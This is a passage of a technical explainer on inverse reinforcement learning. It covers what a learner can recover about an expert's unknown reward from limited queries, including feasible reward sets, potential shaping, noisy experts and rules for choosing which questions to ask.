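# What a learner can recover about an expert's unknown reward from limited interactive access

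## The setting: an expert who knows what to do and a reward nobody has written down

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Someone has to supply the reward, a function that scores what the system does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives chess as a case where this is easy: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has a formula like that for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, although most people can do both. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of someone who can do the task and looks for a reward that would explain it.

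Writing a reward by hand often goes wrong, even when it looks simple. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives the example of a car that is rewarded for parallel parking and may park successfully but box in its neighbours. A good driver would avoid this and could demonstrate how, even without being able to list everything good driving involves.

Sometimes demonstrations are plentiful. Google Maps fitted a model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips, which Rawat and Rust believe to be the largest published use of the method. A robotics laboratory that needs a skilled operator for every demonstration can collect far fewer, so it needs to know how much it can learn about the reward from a handful of demonstrations, and which ones to ask for.

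Rudolf Kalman formulated a version of the problem in control theory, called inverse optimal control, in 1964. In economics, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to choices over time in 1987, to infer people's preferences from what they do. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998. Two years later, Ng and Russell gave methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and encountered a difficulty that has occupied the field ever since, that a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal. The learner in this early work could not choose its demonstrations. In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009), the learner receives a first batch of data, then picks a state and asks the expert which action to take there.

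### States, actions and values

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A start distribution $\mu$ gives the probability of beginning in each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. Together these make up the environment, and adding a reward $r(s,a)$ completes the Markov decision process.

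A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value at a state is the total discounted reward one can expect by starting there and following it:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Some papers instead use a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and no discount, but this changes nothing essential.

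The action value, or Q, is what one can expect after taking a particular action first and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

An optimal policy has the highest value in every state. Its values, $V^*$ and $Q^*$, satisfy the Bellman equation $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*$ comes from the formula above with $V^*$ in place of $V^\pi$. Someone who knows $Q^*$ can act optimally without further planning by choosing the action with the highest $Q^*$ in each state.

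Occupancy describes a policy by where it goes. It is the share of discounted time that the policy spends on each pair of state and action:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\left[s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi\right]$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. Expected reward is then a weighted sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \mu}\left[V^\pi(s_0)\right] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

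Expected reward is linear in occupancy. If an expert's policy is at least as good as some alternative, then the expert's occupancy minus the alternative's, multiplied entry by entry with the true reward and summed, cannot be negative. Each such comparison is a linear inequality on the unknown reward.

### A junction with three roads

Suppose the learner is at a junction and can go to A, B or C. Arriving at A gives a reward of 1, arriving at B gives 0.4 and arriving at C gives 0, and the episode then ends. (Amin and colleagues also attach reward to the transition. The formulas above attach it to the choice of road, which gives the same numbers here.) At the junction, $Q^*$ is therefore 1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, and a policy that picks the roads with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ has value $p_A + 0.4\,p_B$.

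A policy's suboptimality is the difference between an optimal policy's expected reward and its own. Always going to B has a suboptimality of 0.6, always going to C has 1, and choosing at random has about 0.53.

The expert knows the three rewards. The learner knows where each road leads, but not what any of the places is worth. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) pose the general problem in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. The true reward $r^*$ is unknown, and the learner has limited access to an interactive expert who knows the optimal policy for it. If the expert could tell the learner the reward, there would be nothing to solve. Amin and colleagues explicitly assume that the human cannot communicate the reward, but can judge the learner's behaviour and demonstrate better behaviour.

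### Exact experts and noisy ones

What a learner can infer from an answer depends on how the expert chooses it. An exactly optimal expert always takes an action with the highest $Q^*$. At the junction this expert goes to A every time, so the learner gains nothing by asking there more than once.

A soft-optimal expert takes better actions more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\right)}$$

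The number $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how sharply the expert favours the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the expert approaches exact optimality. At the junction the formula gives these probabilities:

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Expert's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
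| no limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Noise in the expert's choices hinders a learner that only wants to copy the expert, but it helps one that wants to recover the reward. The logarithm of the ratio between the soft-optimal expert's probabilities of choosing A and B equals $\beta$ times the difference between the two action values, so a learner that watches this expert long enough can infer how much better A is than B. It can't learn this from an exactly optimal expert. Lopes and colleagues similarly point out that occasional suboptimal actions show the learner how the actions rank, not only which one is best.

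In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bajgar, Gould and colleagues note that a learner with enough knowledge can outperform the expert by dropping the expert's randomness. At $\beta = 1$, the expert at the junction collects an average reward of 0.64, while a learner that has worked out where the expert is heading can collect 1.

An expert with $\beta = 5$ and rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0 behaves exactly like an expert with $\beta = 1$ and rewards of 5, 2 and 0, so a learner cannot tell the two apart from behaviour alone. Most work on noisy experts, including that of Bajgar and colleagues, assumes $\beta$ is known.

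Papers also differ on which action values they use in the formula. Bajgar and colleagues use the ordinary $Q^*$. Others have the expert maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness (the entropy of the policy), which replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth version, $V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))$. Rawat and Rust show that the economists' model leads to the same formula. In that model, people always choose what is best for them, but the observer cannot see part of what they care about, so their choices only look random. At the junction, where no choice follows the first, all these versions give the same action values. Over several steps, the smooth version gives different action values from the ordinary one, and the difference shrinks to zero as $\beta$ grows.

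### What one query returns

A query is one use of the expert, and the number of queries is the learner's budget. In the simplest query, introduced by Lopes and colleagues, the learner picks a state and the expert returns an action. At the junction, the answer would most likely be "A". This assumes that the learner can ask about any state. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) studies a more restricted learner, which has to run its own policy, can ask for the expert's action only at states it visits, and never sees a reward. This learner still has more access than one doing offline imitation, which gets a fixed set of expert trajectories and cannot query the expert.

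Bajgar and colleagues let the learner choose a starting state, from which the expert acts until the episode ends. One query returns a whole trajectory of states and actions, and an action query is the special case of length one. They chose this setup because driving in a simulator for a while is far more natural for a person than labeling hundreds of unconnected snapshots. However, the learner controls only the starting state, and the states that follow depend on chance and the expert's actions.

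The learner may also be able to change the environment. A laboratory, for example, can easily change the friction or mass of an object, while every demonstration takes an operator's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner has a fixed list of environments that share one reward but differ in their dynamics. It picks one and receives a batch of trajectories from it. Amin and colleagues study a less restricted version, in which the learner may design any environment, add a task reward of its own, and see the occupancy of the expert's optimal policy. Suppose the learner closes the road to A and the expert now goes to B. This shows that B is worth at least as much as C, which an exactly optimal expert would never have revealed while the road to A was open.

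In the second half of Amin and colleagues' paper, the learner is corrected by the expert and does not choose its tasks. The tasks arrive in any order, even one picked by an adversary, and the learner proposes a policy for each. If the policy's suboptimality is below some tolerance, the expert says nothing. Otherwise the expert demonstrates the optimal behaviour, and the learner is judged by how many such mistakes it makes. A learner that proposes B at the junction loses 0.6, so it is corrected if the tolerance is 0.5 but can keep choosing B forever if the tolerance is 0.7. The expert's silence is still mildly informative, because it shows that the loss is below the tolerance.

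A stop signal carries the least information. In Pronovost and colleagues' setup, the expert watches the learner act and can press an emergency stop, with a probability $\phi(s,a)$ that depends on the state and the action. This ends the run, and no demonstration follows. In many of their experiments, the simulated expert stops any action whose value is more than a threshold below that of the best action. At the junction, an expert with a threshold of 0.5 stops the learner on the way to B or C, which leaves only A. If the threshold is 0.8, the expert stops only C, so A and B look equally acceptable.

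### Recovering the reward, acting well here, acting well elsewhere

Papers on this subject often use the same name for different goals. One is to recover the reward itself. A biologist who wants to know what drives a mouse through a maze has this goal and may not need a policy. Another is to find a policy with low suboptimality in the environment at hand. Ramachandran and Amir treated the two as separate tasks in 2007. Abbeel and Ng had already shown in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that an algorithm can perform close to the expert's level, measured by the expert's own reward, without necessarily recovering that reward.

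How a learner should allocate its query budget depends on its goal. Bajgar and colleagues observe that a learner that only needs to act well may have nothing more to learn in a state once it knows that one action is worse than another there, while a learner trying to recover the reward may still benefit from knowing how much worse.

Another goal is to act well in new environments, which is what "transfer" usually means. For each environment in a set, Villin and colleagues find the policy that is optimal for the learned reward and calculate its suboptimality under the true reward. Their measure of transfer is the largest suboptimality across the set.

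All three differ at the junction. If an exactly optimal expert answers "A" once, the learner knows enough to act perfectly there. But that answer doesn't help if someone closes the road to A, because the learner then has to know whether B beats C. Even the full ranking may not be enough. Suppose a new junction has one road that leads to A or C with equal chance and another that leads to B for certain. The gamble is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.4, so the learner should take the gamble. If B were worth 0.6, the ranking would be the same, but the learner should choose B.

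The main reason to learn the expert's reward, and not only its behaviour, is that a reward can in principle be used under different dynamics. Villin and colleagues point out that a copied policy is tied to the dynamics in which the expert showed it. Lopes and colleagues add that a learner that understands the task can build its own policy, allowing for differences between itself and its teacher. Economists have long relied on the same idea. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has been among the world's highest for so long that past data can hardly show what a cut would do. The researchers estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how they would behave under other rates.

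Still, the learner does not always need the reward. Amin and colleagues concede that if the same task comes back unchanged, the learner can copy the first demonstration and never need another. A reward that fits the expert's behaviour also may not be the expert's actual reward. For example, the answer "A" fits rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0 as well as it fits rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9.

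## What the optimal policy reveals in a single environment

A learner that asks for actions or watches demonstrations can learn, at most, the expert's whole policy, meaning the action an exactly optimal expert takes in each state or the probabilities with which a soft-optimal expert chooses each action. Even if the learner knows the whole policy and the environment, many rewards are still consistent with that policy, and more queries of this kind in the same environment can't rule them out.

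### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell used the Bellman equation to derive exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. As at the junction, let the reward depend on the state reached, and let the vector $R$ list the reward $R(s)$ for each state $s$. For each action $a$, row $s$ of the matrix $P_a$ lists the probabilities of the next state after taking $a$ in state $s$. Row $s$ of the matrix $P_\pi$ is row $s$ of $P_a$, where $a$ is the action that the policy $\pi$ picks in state $s$.

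Let $w(s)$ be the total discounted reward one can expect from arriving in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, including $R(s)$ itself. Then

$$w = R + \gamma P_\pi w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is below 1.

Taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on is worth the average of $w$ over the possible next states. That average is the entry for $s$ in the vector $P_a w$, so $P_a w$ lists the action values $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for all states at once. The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays, in any state. (If no single departure pays, no longer series of departures does either, because the policy's values then satisfy the Bellman equation for $V^*$.) In symbols, $P_\pi w \geq P_a w$ for every action $a$, or

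$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every } a,$$

where the inequality holds entry by entry. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attaches the reward to the current state instead. There it is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison, which leads to the same condition.

The coefficients of $R$ come from the environment and the expert's policy, and the learner knows both. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the condition gives $n(k-1)$ linear inequalities on the unknown reward, one for each action the expert did not choose in each state.

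### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward that satisfies these inequalities. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also set lower and upper limits on each state's reward, which makes the set a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents.

At the junction, the episode ends on arrival at A, B or C, so $w$ is the reward of that place, and the condition reduces to $R(A) \geq R(B)$ and $R(A) \geq R(C)$. If all three rewards lie between 0 and 1, the possible rewards fill a cube. The feasible ones form a pyramid inside it, with its tip at (0, 0, 0) and the face $R(A) = 1$ as its base. The pyramid takes up a third of the cube, so one answer from an exactly optimal expert removes two thirds of the possibilities.

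The tip of the pyramid is the zero reward, which belongs to the feasible set in every environment because $R = 0$ turns each inequality into $0 \geq 0$. Under this reward every policy is optimal, including the expert's.

Whether the learner can rule out the zero reward depends on what it assumes about ties. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers optimal policies that take every optimal action with some positive probability. If the learner knows that the expert follows such a policy, then an expert who always goes to A must strictly prefer it, which rules out the zero reward. The learner still cannot tell how strong the preference is.

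Demonstrations usually show only part of the policy, because a trajectory covers only the states it passes through. Amin and Singh extend the definition to this case by counting a reward as feasible if at least one of its optimal policies agrees with the demonstration in the states visited. The expert could have done anything in the other states, so the set of feasible rewards is larger than when the whole policy is known.

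They also measured how wrong a learner's estimate of the reward can be after it sees a whole policy in one environment. Their simulated expert moved through a maze on a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10, five squares were worth 1 and the rest nothing. The learner picked one reward from the feasible set by a standard rule, which favours rewards that make the expert's actions clearly better than the alternatives. They tried 100 random mazes with ten settings of the rule, and even the best combination got the reward of some square wrong by more than 5 on average. A different rule might have done somewhat better, but it would still have had to choose a reward using the same inequalities.

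### Different units and different rewards

Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that a different environment could remove from ambiguity that no environment could remove. They call two rewards on the same states behaviourally equivalent if both have the same optimal policies for every choice of actions, transitions and discount factor.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding the same constant to every state gives an equivalent reward. The multiplication only scales both sides of each inequality. The constant $c$ adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to every entry of $w$, which cancels in $(P_\pi - P_a)w$ because each row of $P_\pi$ and of $P_a$ sums to one. This assumes that the process runs forever. If an action could end it early, adding a constant reward of −1 per step could make ending it sooner optimal. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and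 1. Amin and Singh prove that two rewards are equivalent only if they become identical once each has been shifted and scaled to run from 0 to 1.

They call this representational unidentifiability and argue that it is superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. What they call experimental unidentifiability is more serious. It occurs when two rewards that are not equivalent both explain what the expert did, because they lead to the same behavior in that environment.

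Their example is a maze in which the expert always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is worth anything, or perhaps another square, y, is worth something too, though less than x, and happens to lie on a shortest path the expert would have taken anyway. The two explanations predict different routes when the walls are different. In one such maze, the expert goes to y when it is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If the expert stays put on arrival and the discount factor is 0.9, this choice shows that y is worth at least $0.9^7$, or about 48%, of what x is worth.

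No experiment with an exactly optimal expert can rule out the zero reward, even though it is equivalent to the true reward only if the true reward is constant. Amin and Singh count it as representational. Under their definition of success, the learner must find a reward equivalent to the true one, except that any output counts if the true reward is constant. Without this exception no learner could succeed, because an indifferent expert may behave just like one whose reward is not constant.

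The scale of the unknown reward matters once the learner has to weigh it against a known one. In the 2017 paper with the parking car, Amin and colleagues assume that the expert always maximises the sum of an unknown personal reward, which stays the same across tasks, and a known task reward. They find that two personal rewards are equivalent across all such tasks only if they differ by a constant, so rescaling a personal reward generally no longer gives an equivalent one.

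At the junction, for example, suppose the personal reward is 1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, and a task adds 0.8 for going to B. The totals are 1, 1.2 and 0, so the expert goes to B. If the personal reward were twice as large, the totals would be 2, 1.6 and 0, and the expert would go to A. Without the task, the expert would go to A in both cases, so nobody could tell the two personal rewards apart. The known 0.8 gives a unit for measuring the unknown reward. Adding 5 to all three personal rewards would still not change the expert's choice.

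### What a noisy expert adds

At the junction, a soft-optimal expert with $\beta = 5$ goes to A with probability 0.947, to B with probability 0.047 and to C with probability 0.006. It chooses A about 20 times as often as B, so the rewards of A and B differ by $\ln(20)/\beta \approx 0.6$. It chooses A about 148 times as often as C, so the rewards of A and C differ by $\ln(148)/\beta \approx 1$. The reward cannot be zero everywhere, because the expert would then choose each road a third of the time.

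Over several steps, gaps between action values are not yet gaps between rewards, since an action value also includes what comes later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly what remains open. Their expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. They write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, and assume that the learner knows it. The expert's probabilities then satisfy

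$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right],$$

where $V$ is the smooth value function. Substituting the second equation into the first and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right].$$

The learner knows the first term but not $V$. The theorem of Cao and colleagues is that the policy says nothing about $V$ at all. Take any function $v$ of the state, put it in place of $V$, and the formula produces a reward for which the observed policy is soft-optimal. To check this, insert that reward into the smooth Bellman equation:

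$$\lambda \log \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')]}{\lambda}\right) = \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{v(s)}{\lambda}\right) = v(s).$$

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to one. So $v$ solves the equation, and since the solution is unique, $v$ is the value function for this reward.

Two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy therefore differ by some $\phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s')]$, where $\phi$ is the difference between their value functions. This change is called potential shaping, and $\phi$ is the potential. Conversely, potential shaping never changes the soft-optimal policy in this environment, because it shifts all action values in a state by the same amount, $\phi(s)$.

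Economists had this result first, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits it to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar on choices over time. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, restate it for both economics and inverse reinforcement learning as the result that behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to infinitely many states and actions over a fixed number of steps. They add that if the learner sees only runs from one start distribution, the reward is also unconstrained anywhere those runs never reach. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that the ambiguity is also the same for a noisy expert who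 uses the ordinary $Q^*$ without a bonus for randomness.

Noise in the expert's choices reduces the number of unknowns in the reward. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so a noisy expert's policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers and leaves $n$ unknown, one value of $v$ per state. On a grid with 100 squares and five actions, this reduces the unknowns from 500 to 100, whereas an exactly optimal expert's policy provides only 400 inequalities, which leave all 500 numbers undetermined.

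One can write the rewards that fit an exactly optimal expert in nearly the same form:

$$r(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\right] - g(s,a).$$

Here $g(s,a)$ is the loss from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero for the action the expert takes and can be any nonnegative number for every other action. For the soft-optimal expert, $-\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ replaces this term, and the learner can compute it from the policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the corresponding result for experts who take every optimal action with positive probability. Such an expert's behaviour doesn't distinguish between rewards that make the same actions optimal.

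Cao and colleagues note an extreme case for the exactly optimal expert, in which a reward that is positive for the expert's actions and zero for all others fits perfectly but contains no information beyond the policy itself. Similarly, for the noisy expert, setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the reward $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is about −0.01, −0.61 and −1.01 for the three roads. Van der Laan and colleagues call the logarithm of the policy a particularly simple representative of all the rewards that fit.

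Along any run, the terms that potential shaping adds cancel from one step to the next and leave only $\phi$ at the start, which no policy can influence. All the rewards that fit therefore agree on how much better one policy is than another in this environment, so the remaining ambiguity does not stop the learner from acting well in it. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to compare policies without deciding which reward is the true one. For example, the learner can work out that always going to B loses 0.6 and always going to C loses 1.

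This assumes that the learner knows the expert's choice probabilities exactly, and they become harder to estimate as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta = 5$, a learner that asks 100 times at the junction has a better than even chance of never seeing C. With $\beta = 20$, the expert picks A about 160,000 times as often as B. The exact probabilities still determine the reward gap of 0.6, but no realistic number of queries would be enough to estimate it. The learner also needs the right $\beta$, which it cannot infer from behaviour. Van der Laan and colleagues set their equivalent of $\beta$ to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

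### The road or the destination

So far, it has not mattered whether the reward at the junction comes from choosing a road or from arriving somewhere. Switching between the two is an example of potential shaping, and the difference matters once the roads change.

Roads 1, 2 and 3 lead to A, B and C respectively. Under the road reward, choosing road 1 gives 1, road 2 gives 0.4 and road 3 gives 0, and the places give nothing. Under the place reward, choosing a road gives nothing, but one step later A gives 1.11, B gives 0.44 and C gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, these later amounts are worth 1, 0.4 and 0 at the junction. The two rewards differ by potential shaping, with $\phi$ equal to 1.11 at A, 0.44 at B and 0 everywhere else. The exact expert behaves the same way under both rewards, and so does the noisy expert.

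Now someone rebuilds the junction so that road 1 leads to C and road 3 leads to A.

| Reward | Junction | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road reward | original | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | road 1 |
| Place reward | original | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | road 1 |
| Road reward | rebuilt | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | road 1 |
| Place reward | rebuilt | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | road 3 |

If the expert cares about the place and the learner has settled on the road reward, the learner drives to C and loses 1, the largest possible loss here. No amount of watching the expert at the original junction would rule out this mistake.

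The example is consistent with a 1999 result by Ng and co-authors, cited by Cao and colleagues, that potential shaping never changes the optimal policies in any environment. That result concerns a potential term that depends on the state actually reached, whereas the term in the formula for $r(s,a)$ is an average over next states under the old transitions. The place reward for road 1 is zero because a deduction of 0.9 times $\phi(A)$ cancels the original reward of 1. Once road 1 leads to C, the deduction should be 0.9 times $\phi(C)$, which is zero, but the learner's table of rewards still includes the old deduction.

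*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a separate source of ambiguity, for rewards that may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Besides potential shaping, the learner can change the reward for each possible next state, as long as the average for each state and action stays the same. Road 1 never leads to C at the original junction, so the learner can't determine the reward for taking road 1 and arriving at C. The best choice at the rebuilt junction depends on that reward.

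Also watching the expert at the rebuilt junction would settle the question here. Cao and colleagues show that a noisy expert's behavior in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant.

### Assumptions that narrow the set

A learner confined to one environment can still narrow things down by assuming something about the reward. Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. Kang's example is a study by Rust of when to replace bus engines, in which the cost of a new engine is part of the model and the data only have to reveal the rest. Let $a_s$ be the action in state $s$ whose reward is known to be zero. The formula of Cao and colleagues then becomes an equation for $v$ alone:

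$$v(s) = -\lambda \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[v(s') \mid s, a_s\right].$$

It has one solution, and with $v$ known, the reward of every other action follows.

Kang calls this assumption a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is right as long as the environment stays the same. But at the junction, the only action at A, B or C is to leave, so the assumption sets the reward for leaving to zero and the learner recovers the road reward. If the expert cares about the place, the learner takes the wrong road after the rebuilding. The assumption is safe for transfer only when the reward it fixes is actually known, as the price of an engine may be.

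Another option is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, which rules out the road reward. Kang shows that a noisy expert's behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant exactly when every potential whose shaping term is the same for all actions in each state is constant. The junction does not meet this condition. The expert's choices determine the differences between A, B and C, but the expert passes through the junction whatever it does next, so the reward for being there could be anything.

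A deadline can help too. Cao and colleagues consider a noisy expert with a fixed number of steps, a reward that stays the same over time and a known final reward. On the last step, the expert weighs only the immediate reward and the known final reward, so its choices reveal how immediate rewards differ. Earlier choices also depend on the future, and comparing them with those on the last step separates the effect of immediate rewards from that of future ones. This determines the reward up to a constant if the expert can be in any of the states just before the deadline and if different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different states. The learner needs many complete runs to learn how the expert's action probabilities change as the deadline approaches.

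## Choosing which questions to ask in one environment

A learner with ten queries usually cannot learn the expert's whole policy, so it has to choose where to ask. Suppose a side road joins the route after the turning to A, so that a driver on it can reach only B or C. Asking an exactly optimal expert at the junction again would reveal nothing new, but one query on the side road would show whether B or C is worth more.

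Whether this is worth a query depends on the learner's goal and whether it ever starts on the side road. Here the environment is fixed and the learner chooses only the state. In the work of Villin and colleagues, the learner can also choose the environment.

### Updating a belief after each answer

Most methods for choosing queries are Bayesian, like the one Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007 for learning from a fixed set of demonstrations. The learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution $p(r)$ over possible rewards. It picks a starting state, sees what the expert does from there and works out how likely each reward made that behaviour. This gives a new distribution, the posterior, which the learner uses to pick the next starting state, and so on until the budget runs out. If $\mathcal{D}_n$ is the data after $n$ queries, the posterior is

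$$p(r \mid \mathcal{D}_n) \;\propto\; p(r) \prod_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}_n} \pi_r(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_r$ is the policy a soft-optimal expert would follow if the reward were $r$. The transition probabilities drop out because they are the same under every reward.

For example, suppose the learner knows that A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and thinks B is equally likely to be worth 0.4 or 0.9. An expert with $\beta = 5$ goes to B about 5% of the time if B is worth 0.4, and 38% of the time if B is worth 0.9. The probability that B is worth 0.9 rises from 50% to 89% if the expert answers "B" at the junction, and falls to 40% if the expert answers "A".

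The learner can also calculate in advance how much an answer will help on average. Entropy, written $H$, measures how uncertain a distribution is, and a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The expected information gain about an unknown quantity $X$ is the average drop in its entropy once the learner has seen the expert's trajectory $\tau$ from the starting state $s_0$:

$$I(\tau; X \mid s_0, \mathcal{D}_n) = H(X \mid \mathcal{D}_n) - \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[H(X \mid \mathcal{D}_n, \tau)\right].$$

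In the example, the learner has one bit of uncertainty about the value of B, and a query at the junction removes 0.13 bits on average. A query on the side road removes only 0.04 bits, because the expert would usually choose B over C there whichever value B has, 88% of the time if B is worth 0.4 and 99% if it is worth 0.9. An exactly optimal expert would reveal nothing about the value of B in either place, since A is better than B and B is better than C at both values.

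Larger problems have no simple formula for the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues approximated it with random samples, which took between five seconds and five minutes after each query, depending on the size of the problem. They also tried variational inference, an approximation that takes less computation, but its uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing queries.

### Asking where the expert's action is uncertain

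Lopes and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing queries in 2009. The learner asks in the state where it is most uncertain about the expert's action probabilities:

$$\alpha^{\text{Lopes}}(s) = H(\Pi_s \mid \mathcal{D}_n),$$

where $\Pi_s$ is the list of probabilities with which the expert takes each action in $s$. Bajgar and colleagues constructed an example with two states in which this wastes queries. In one state, action 1 is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and action 2 is worth 1. The learner already knows that it should take action 1, but has one bit of uncertainty about how often the expert does. In the other state, each action is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, independently of the other. The learner doesn't know which is better, but its uncertainty is only 0.86 bits, because the two are equally good 82% of the time. It therefore asks in the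 state where it already knows what to do.

The numbers in this example are somewhat artificial. With $\beta = 2$, the expert takes action 1 more than 99.9% of the time whether it is worth 5 or 7. In practice, the learner sorts probabilities into bins (Bajgar and colleagues used ten in their experiments), and both values would fall into the same bin. But the problem remains if action 1 is worth 1.55 or 2.5 instead. The expert then takes it 75% or 95% of the time. These probabilities fall into different bins, and the learner still asks in the wrong state.

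Brown, Cui and Niekum proposed a rule in 2018 that looks at what the learner stands to lose. The learner asks in the state with the highest value at risk:

$$\alpha^{\text{Brown}}(s) = \text{VaR}_\delta\left(V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \mid \mathcal{D}_n\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's current policy, and the value at risk is a loss that the learner estimates it will exceed with only a small probability $\delta$, such as 5%. The weakness is that a large loss from one state may come from a bad choice made later in another state.

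Suppose one action at an entrance gives 2 and the other gives −2, and both lead to an exit where one action gives 10 and the other −10. The learner does not know which action is better in either place, so it chooses at random. With a discount factor of 0.9, its average loss relative to the best actions is 11 if it starts at the entrance and 10 if it starts at the exit. If it asks where this loss is larger, it asks at the entrance. When both starts are equally likely, its expected loss is 10.5. An answer at the entrance reduces this to 9.5, while an answer at the exit would have reduced it to 1.

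Kweon, Hwang and Park extended active querying to whole trajectories in 2023. Their learner predicts the expert's actions by averaging over the posterior, and chooses the starting state from which the entropies of the predicted actions add up to the most:

$$\alpha^{\text{Kweon}}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{s_t \in \tau} H(a \mid s_t, \mathcal{D}_n)\right].$$

This can go wrong because the entropy of an action has two parts:

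$$H(a \mid s, \mathcal{D}_n) = I(a; r \mid s, \mathcal{D}_n) + \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[H(a \mid s, r)\right].$$

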